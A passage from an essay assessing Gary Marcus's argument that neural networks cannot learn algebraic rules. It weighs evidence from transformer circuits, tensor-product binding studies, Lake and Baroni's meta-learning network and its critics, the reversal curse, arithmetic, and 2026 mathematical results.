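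This MLP differs from the ones Marcus analysed because it represents each token as 64 learned numbers and uses the same numbers wherever the token appears, including in the output. Marcus's networks had separate input and output nodes for each digit or word, with separate weights. In this MLP, changing a token's vector in one position changes it in every position. The later layers have different weights for different positions, but every token in the vocabulary passes through those weights as 64 numbers, so training on some tokens affects how the network processes others. Li and Webb did not train an MLP with separate token vectors for each position, which would have tested Marcus's claim more directly.

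One of their experiments does match his second case, a known symbol in a new role. In the most extreme version, half the tokens appeared in training only as A and the other half only as B, and the test swapped the two groups. Every token had been a correct answer under one rule, and the test required it under the other. This is much like Marcus's simulation in which the network had produced a final 1 when inverting digits but never when copying them. The MLP failed this test with 100 tokens but was perfect with 10,000.

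Whether that success contradicts Marcus depends on how one defines the training space. The test items lie outside it if it is defined by which tokens filled which roles, but they probably lie inside it if it is defined by the 64 numbers that encode each token, since 5,000 different tokens in each role would vary all of those numbers thoroughly. With a vocabulary of 100, only 50 tokens filled each role, which is too few to span 64 dimensions. Marcus had told Elman that a distributed encoding helps only if training has varied every feature that the test requires, and the result fits that condition. It also shows that the condition is much easier to meet than his examples suggest, and that meeting it does not require attention.

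Li and Webb did not deliberately withhold any token from training altogether, so their experiments provide little evidence about unseen symbols. They also did not establish how the MLP solves the task. Their transformers developed the symbol abstraction heads of the three-stage circuit that Yang and colleagues found in large models, but not the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads.

### Marcus's five requirements

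In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus lists five requirements for a rule-using system. It must distinguish variables from instances, represent relationships between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply operations to arbitrary instances, and extract relationships between variables from training examples.

Transformers do well at distinguishing variables from instances and representing relationships between variables. The circuit that Yang and colleagues traced does both, although it separates roles from tokens imperfectly.

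Yang and colleagues assumed binding without demonstrating it, but better evidence for it now exists. Marcus discusses a method of binding called the *tensor product*, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It represents the instance and the variable as lists of numbers and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. If *John* is (1, 1, 0) and *agent* is (0, 1, 1), their binding is a grid with the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The sum of several such grids represents a whole sentence, with each word bound to its role.

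Smolensky and others have since looked for this structure in trained networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated networks' internal vectors with sums of tensor products, followed by a linear transformation. When they replaced the original vectors with these approximations, the networks' behaviour changed little. The result held for small MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers, and for seven large language models.

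They could also edit the bindings. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they changed the role of *clever* in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time, and edits of all kinds about 90%.

A network could produce such results by storing a separate code for every pair of word and role. To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted their approximation without certain pairs, for example leaving out every sentence with *scientist* as its subject. For almost every network, the approximation still predicted the missing pairs far better than chance, which it could not do if the codes were unrelated. The networks themselves had seen those pairs in training, so the experiment is evidence about how they encode roles but does not test whether they can handle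 a word in a new role.

Transformers fall short at applying operations to arbitrary instances. They can copy familiar tokens in new arrangements, but the copying theorem gives good reason to doubt that a standard transformer can produce a token that never appeared in its training data. How much this matters for a comparison with people is debatable, because a person who repeats *blicket* is also combining familiar sounds.

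The requirement to extract relationships from training examples is ambiguous for a language model, because the examples could be those in the prompt or those in the training data. Two examples in the prompt are often enough, but Wessel's results suggest that they mostly select and strengthen a circuit that already exists. The model does extract the relationships from its training data, which is an enormous amount of text.

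### Implementing rules or eliminating them

For familiar tokens, transformers come close to meeting Marcus's requirements. One reading is that they vindicate him, because he objected to a particular family of networks and thought its weaknesses justified a search for alternatives. He also insisted that some MLPs "implement—rather than eliminate—algebraic rules".

People were making this argument about GPT-2 as early as 2019. GPT-2 had structure that the older networks lacked, and it wrote fluent, grammatical English. Either it implemented operations over variables, even though nothing in its design looks like a rule, or those operations are less essential to language than Marcus thought. In 2019 nobody could tell which. The circuits that researchers have since traced favour the view that transformers implement such operations, at least for simple patterns.

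Li and Webb found that sharing token vectors across positions and training on varied data were enough for an MLP to solve their task. This complicates the part of this reading that credits the transformer's design, because attention may mainly make the rules quicker to learn.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue instead that abilities once thought to require symbols can no longer show that the mind's own processes are symbolic. For decades, researchers argued that human minds must use symbols because people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce entirely new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do much the same. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues still think that symbolic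 systems such as grammar and logic help to describe the problems that minds solve.

The two readings conflict less than they appear to. Griffiths and colleagues base their argument on how networks behave, and they accept that a better understanding of what produces that behaviour could restore the case for symbols. McCoy, an author of both papers, and his colleagues now argue that the internal structure they found counts against eliminating symbols. They think networks approximate a symbol system rather than simply implement one.

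Their edits failed about 10% of the time, which is weak support for this view, since the researchers may have chosen slightly wrong roles. Stronger evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. It was 71% accurate on GPT-OSS's real vectors and 96% accurate on the tensor-product approximations, although it had trained only on the real ones. The decoder had apparently learned to use a symbolic structure that the real vectors follow only roughly.

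Marcus foresaw this difficulty in *Relations between Variables*, where he mentions a project, in which Smolensky took part, to develop learning algorithms that are less local than back-propagation. If the project succeeded, he wrote, an important open question would be whether the result was an alternative to operations over variables or an implementation of them.

The case against Marcus is stronger on whether the machinery for rules has to be built in. None of these networks started with variables or rules, and training produced something close to both. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain that networks can be made to combine familiar parts in new ways either by designing the architecture for it or by *metalearning*, in which a network practises learning many different tasks. They suggest that training on large amounts of text works partly as metalearning.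 If so, the model learns the machinery during training, before any prompt arrives.

This is limited evidence about people, because language models train on text, computer code and mathematics produced by people who already use symbolic systems, and the models may be picking up structure that those people put there. The models also need far more data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens, and networks trained on as much language as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Rules can evidently emerge without innate machinery for them, but nobody has shown that they can emerge this way from the language a child hears.

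## Do rules learned in context hold outside the training distribution?

Marcus responds to successes like these by arguing that the rules fail on inputs unlike the model's training data. This claim is hard to test on a large language model, because few people know what its training data contain. But Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on data they generated themselves, and critics have since tested it near the limits of what those data cover.

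### Practising on invented languages

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They held that neural networks do not explain this. Lake and Baroni (2023) took up this challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using a method they call *meta-learning for compositionality*.

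They trained an ordinary transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 small tasks. Each task has its own invented language, in which four words stand for colours and three are functions that repeat or rearrange colours. The network receives some phrases with their translations, plus a new phrase to translate. The words' meanings change from task to task, so the network has to work them out from the examples. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it handles a new language purely by in-context learning.

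The language that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people came with 14 examples, including these nine:

| Phrase | Translation |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

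The examples suggest how to translate "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". In them, *wif* appears to repeat the preceding colour three times, *zup* to put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and *kiki* to swap what comes before it with what comes after. The last two examples show that *kiki* applies last. So "gazzer zup fep" gives green red green, "dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow, and *kiki* swaps the two, giving yellow yellow yellow green red green. The examples use *gazzer* only on its own, and all their translations are shorter than this one.

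Twenty-five people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The best network from ten training runs was right every time, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% across runs. When they sampled from the best network's possible answers instead of taking its top choice, it was right 82.4% of the time. This is close to the human score partly because they had deliberately paired a fifth of the training queries with the kinds of wrong answer that people give. The same transformer, trained in the usual way on the 14 examples alone, got nothing right.

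The method also did well on parts of two older benchmarks. In SCAN, a network turns instructions such as "walk twice" into actions, and in COGS it turns sentences into logical formulas. After one example of "jump" by itself, the network used the word in longer SCAN instructions with an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer without the meta-learning. But its error rate was 100% on SCAN instructions that call for longer sequences of actions and on three kinds of COGS sentence with new, more complex structures.

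Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method depends on a new task as a whole resembling the training tasks, though the test phrase can be unlike the examples within that task. The combination of *gazzer* with *zup* and *kiki* is new only within this one language. Across the training tasks, the network has seen *gazzer* in every role, so the word is neither an unseen symbol nor a known symbol in a new role. They also concede, citing Marcus, that the network cannot output a symbol it has never encountered.

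### How far the rules stretch

The network may have memorized its rules. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst et al., 2025) found that, ignoring the specific words and colours, 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages had a combination of function rules that also occurred in training. It also found that the network did badly on some languages, with accuracies of 41%, 52% and 54% on the worst three. In the worst, the network confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

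I don't think memorization fully explains the results, because Lake and Baroni also tested 26 function rules that never occurred in training, and their best networks applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. But those rules were built from the same parts as the training rules and were no longer than the longest training rule.

The more damaging evidence comes from Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested the version of the network with the best record, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the human experiment, generated 100 random phrases, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

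The network often mistranslated the phrase that, in the table's words, is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", although it correctly translated "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs by one word. Across all assignments, it got the first phrase right 46% of the time. Its accuracy was 62% when the word that the examples had used only in isolation was assigned green, but 16% when that word was assigned yellow, even though nothing in the task makes yellow harder than green.

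Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, accuracy rose to 64%, but it still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. (If answers that follow from a different grouping of the words also count as correct, the overall figures are 70% and 86%.) Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a reply.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of *wif* from "repeat three times" to "repeat *n* times". In training, every function had returned between two and eight colours. The network learned the new meaning for *n* from 2 to 8, though less accurately for the higher values, and failed at 1 and 9. Outside that range, it failed even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples.

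The network may have failed at *n* = 9 because no translation in training was longer than eight colours, so it had never had to write a ninth. This does not explain the failure at *n* = 1, since the network had often written a single colour. A function that repeats its argument once is the identity function, f(x) = x, which is Marcus's favourite example. When retrained without functions that return four colours, the network could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though training included shorter and longer outputs. Making all lengths from two to eight equally common in training produced a network that struggled to generalize at all.

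Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on these phrases, but anyone who understands "three times" and "five times" would almost certainly understand "four times". The network is tiny, and a large language model has surely seen things repeated once, four times and nine times, so large models may not fail at this. But the result does show that practice at learning in context moves the boundary of the training space from individual items to whole tasks, without removing it. Lake had accepted this limit before the criticism appeared. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) describe meta-learning as "inherently limited" by how well networks generalize out of distribution, and expect a model that has practised one kind of problem to fail on very different kinds.

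### Behaving systematically and explaining it

Goodale and Mascarenhas have a second objection, which would apply even if the network had made no mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, and they never denied that a neural network could behave systematically.

Suppose a language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could memorize them as a list and use the language perfectly. But if every speaker knows all four, memorization doesn't explain why nobody knows only three. Building sentences from *a*, *b* and R would explain it, because whatever lets a speaker build aRb also lets them build bRa.

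This is a fair reading of the 1988 challenge, and Lake and Baroni claimed to have met it. The challenge requires more than Marcus's test of free generalization, which concerns what a network does with new items after training. The circuits that Yang and colleagues traced are part of the explanation, because they show how a model applies one rule to many tokens. They do not show that training had to produce such a circuit, and in Lake and Baroni's network it evidently produced something less consistent.

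### Marcus and Alexander

Marcus's recent arguments are mostly about large language models, and some are much more relevant than others to his 2001 claim.

In 2022 Marcus debated the blogger Scott Alexander, who had pointed out that newer models kept solving problems that Marcus had shown older ones failing. A later version of GPT-3 solved four of six prompts that the original had failed. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted the improvement but saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still had no understanding of the world to reason from. He noted that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old version failed, so he could not have noticed any that the new version did worse on. Marcus also offered to bet that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

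Alexander declined because he expected them to find failures too. He argued that failures which shrink as models grow are poor evidence of a dead end. He suspected that human logic is built from pattern-matching, and reported that a five-year-old he knew had scored 73% on Marcus's questions, against 63% for GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and the same chance that human-level AI would arrive without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic components that Marcus favours.

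I think Alexander had the better argument, at least about what the failures prove. Someone who bets that they can find *some* mistakes will almost always win, and winning doesn't show whether the system lacks rules or applies them unreliably. But neither man discussed in-context learning, and using common sense about cows and dry cleaners is very different from copying an arbitrary symbol.

### The reversal curse

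The *reversal curse*, discovered in 2023, is much closer to Marcus's original argument. Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Their models scored zero when asked to reverse invented facts. With real celebrities, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Pfeiffer's son.

In a blog post, Marcus traced the failure to the problem he had described in *The Algebraic Mind*: training examples never cover every case, and a system without explicit variables cannot extrapolate beyond them. The comparison is a good one because the failure resembles his output independence, in which learning to produce one output does not help a system produce another. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but A is never the target after B.

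However, models answer the reversed question correctly when the fact is in the prompt. Evans told Marcus this, and Marcus reported it in the same post. He called it "matching a template" and complained that the models could not carry the abstraction from one context to another. In his posts on Alexander, the reversal curse, multiplication and the 2026 models, this is the closest he comes to discussing in-context learning, which he never mentions by name.

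Marcus's answer is too hasty, because matching a template with a slot that accepts any name is very close to what he called an operation over variables. He is right, though, that the ability does not carry over to facts stored in the weights. The reversal curse therefore supports his account of how networks learn from training data, but it does not weaken the reply based on in-context learning.

The 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. The Cruise example no longer works as a test because so many articles about the reversal curse state the fact in both directions. A model with web search can also bring a fact into its prompt, where reversal works. Neither change shows whether the newest models, without search, still fail to reverse newly invented facts they were trained on.

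### Long multiplication

In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, Marcus (2023) made a similar argument from arithmetic. MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records, got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% to 7% for two OpenAI models. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that it was "generalizing by similarity" to its training examples and had never learned the multiplication algorithm, which is built into pocket calculators.

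Accuracy would fall as the numbers get longer if a model relied on similarity to its training examples, but also if it applied a correct rule with occasional errors. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products, not counting the carrying and adding. A system that applied the correct procedure but got 0.5% of those products wrong would get all 25 right about 88% of the time. For ten-digit numbers, which take 100 products, that drops to about 61%. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at which steps go wrong.

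Marcus also changed his standard of comparison. In 2001 he objected that networks did not generalize as people do. People are bad at multiplying five-digit numbers in their heads, but in the reversal post Marcus says he would not accept human limitations as an excuse for a computer. That is a reasonable standard for a tool such as a calculator, but it is a different argument from the one in his book.

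With a code interpreter, a current model can multiply numbers exactly if it copies them correctly into the program. Without one, it can write out its working, as the better models now do routinely. Scores from 2023 are almost no guide to how accurate written working is today, and high scores on harder mathematics can't replace a test of multiplication without tools, on twenty-digit numbers for example.

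### Do symbolic tools vindicate Marcus?

Since 2025 Marcus has increasingly argued that the best systems succeed because they are no longer pure neural networks. He has long favoured *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines networks with conventional symbolic programs. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) cites two of that year's language models as evidence for this approach. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) makes the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose leaked source code included a 3,167-line component that he described as classical symbolic AI.

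In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The benchmark's organizers reported that it wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment as it went. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

Marcus has a case if his claim is about engineering. Prominent researchers had advised against adding symbolic components. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Yet systems that write and run code are now common.

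It is much less clear that tools vindicate Marcus's 2001 argument. An interpreter multiplies correctly whatever the network has learned, so its success isn't evidence for or against the network having rules of its own. To write the program, the model also has to select multiplication and put the right two numbers in the right places, which already involves assigning items to variables. The same applies to Astra's notes, which, as far as the published examples show, are text that the model wrote and then had to read back using in-context learning. Tools may make up for unreliable rules in the network, but the network needs some rules to use them.

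Marcus still holds that the unreliability is fundamental. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scale is not enough and point out that large models still struggle to do symbolic reasoning reliably.

### Hard proofs and easy questions

Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only generalize to cases near their training examples. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

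A model cannot look up a proof of an open problem. Writing one requires repeatedly applying general statements to particular objects, and one wrong substitution can ruin the proof. The Xena Project (2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every such step. These models can evidently apply rules to new items through long chains of reasoning.

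Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, replied that the results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might come from clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, partly addresses the failure rate by reporting that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A low success rate on open problems doesn't discredit the results, since a mathematician needs only one proof that works, but it matters for inferring free generalization, which is a claim about *every* item in a class.

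Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Humanity's First Exam*, which has 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average score fell to 86%.

That may have a different cause from the similar pattern in Lake and Baroni's network, where changing one word or colour could turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that made random errors on 3% of tries would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time, even if the wording had no effect on it. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads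 a picture may still apply the right rule to its misreading.
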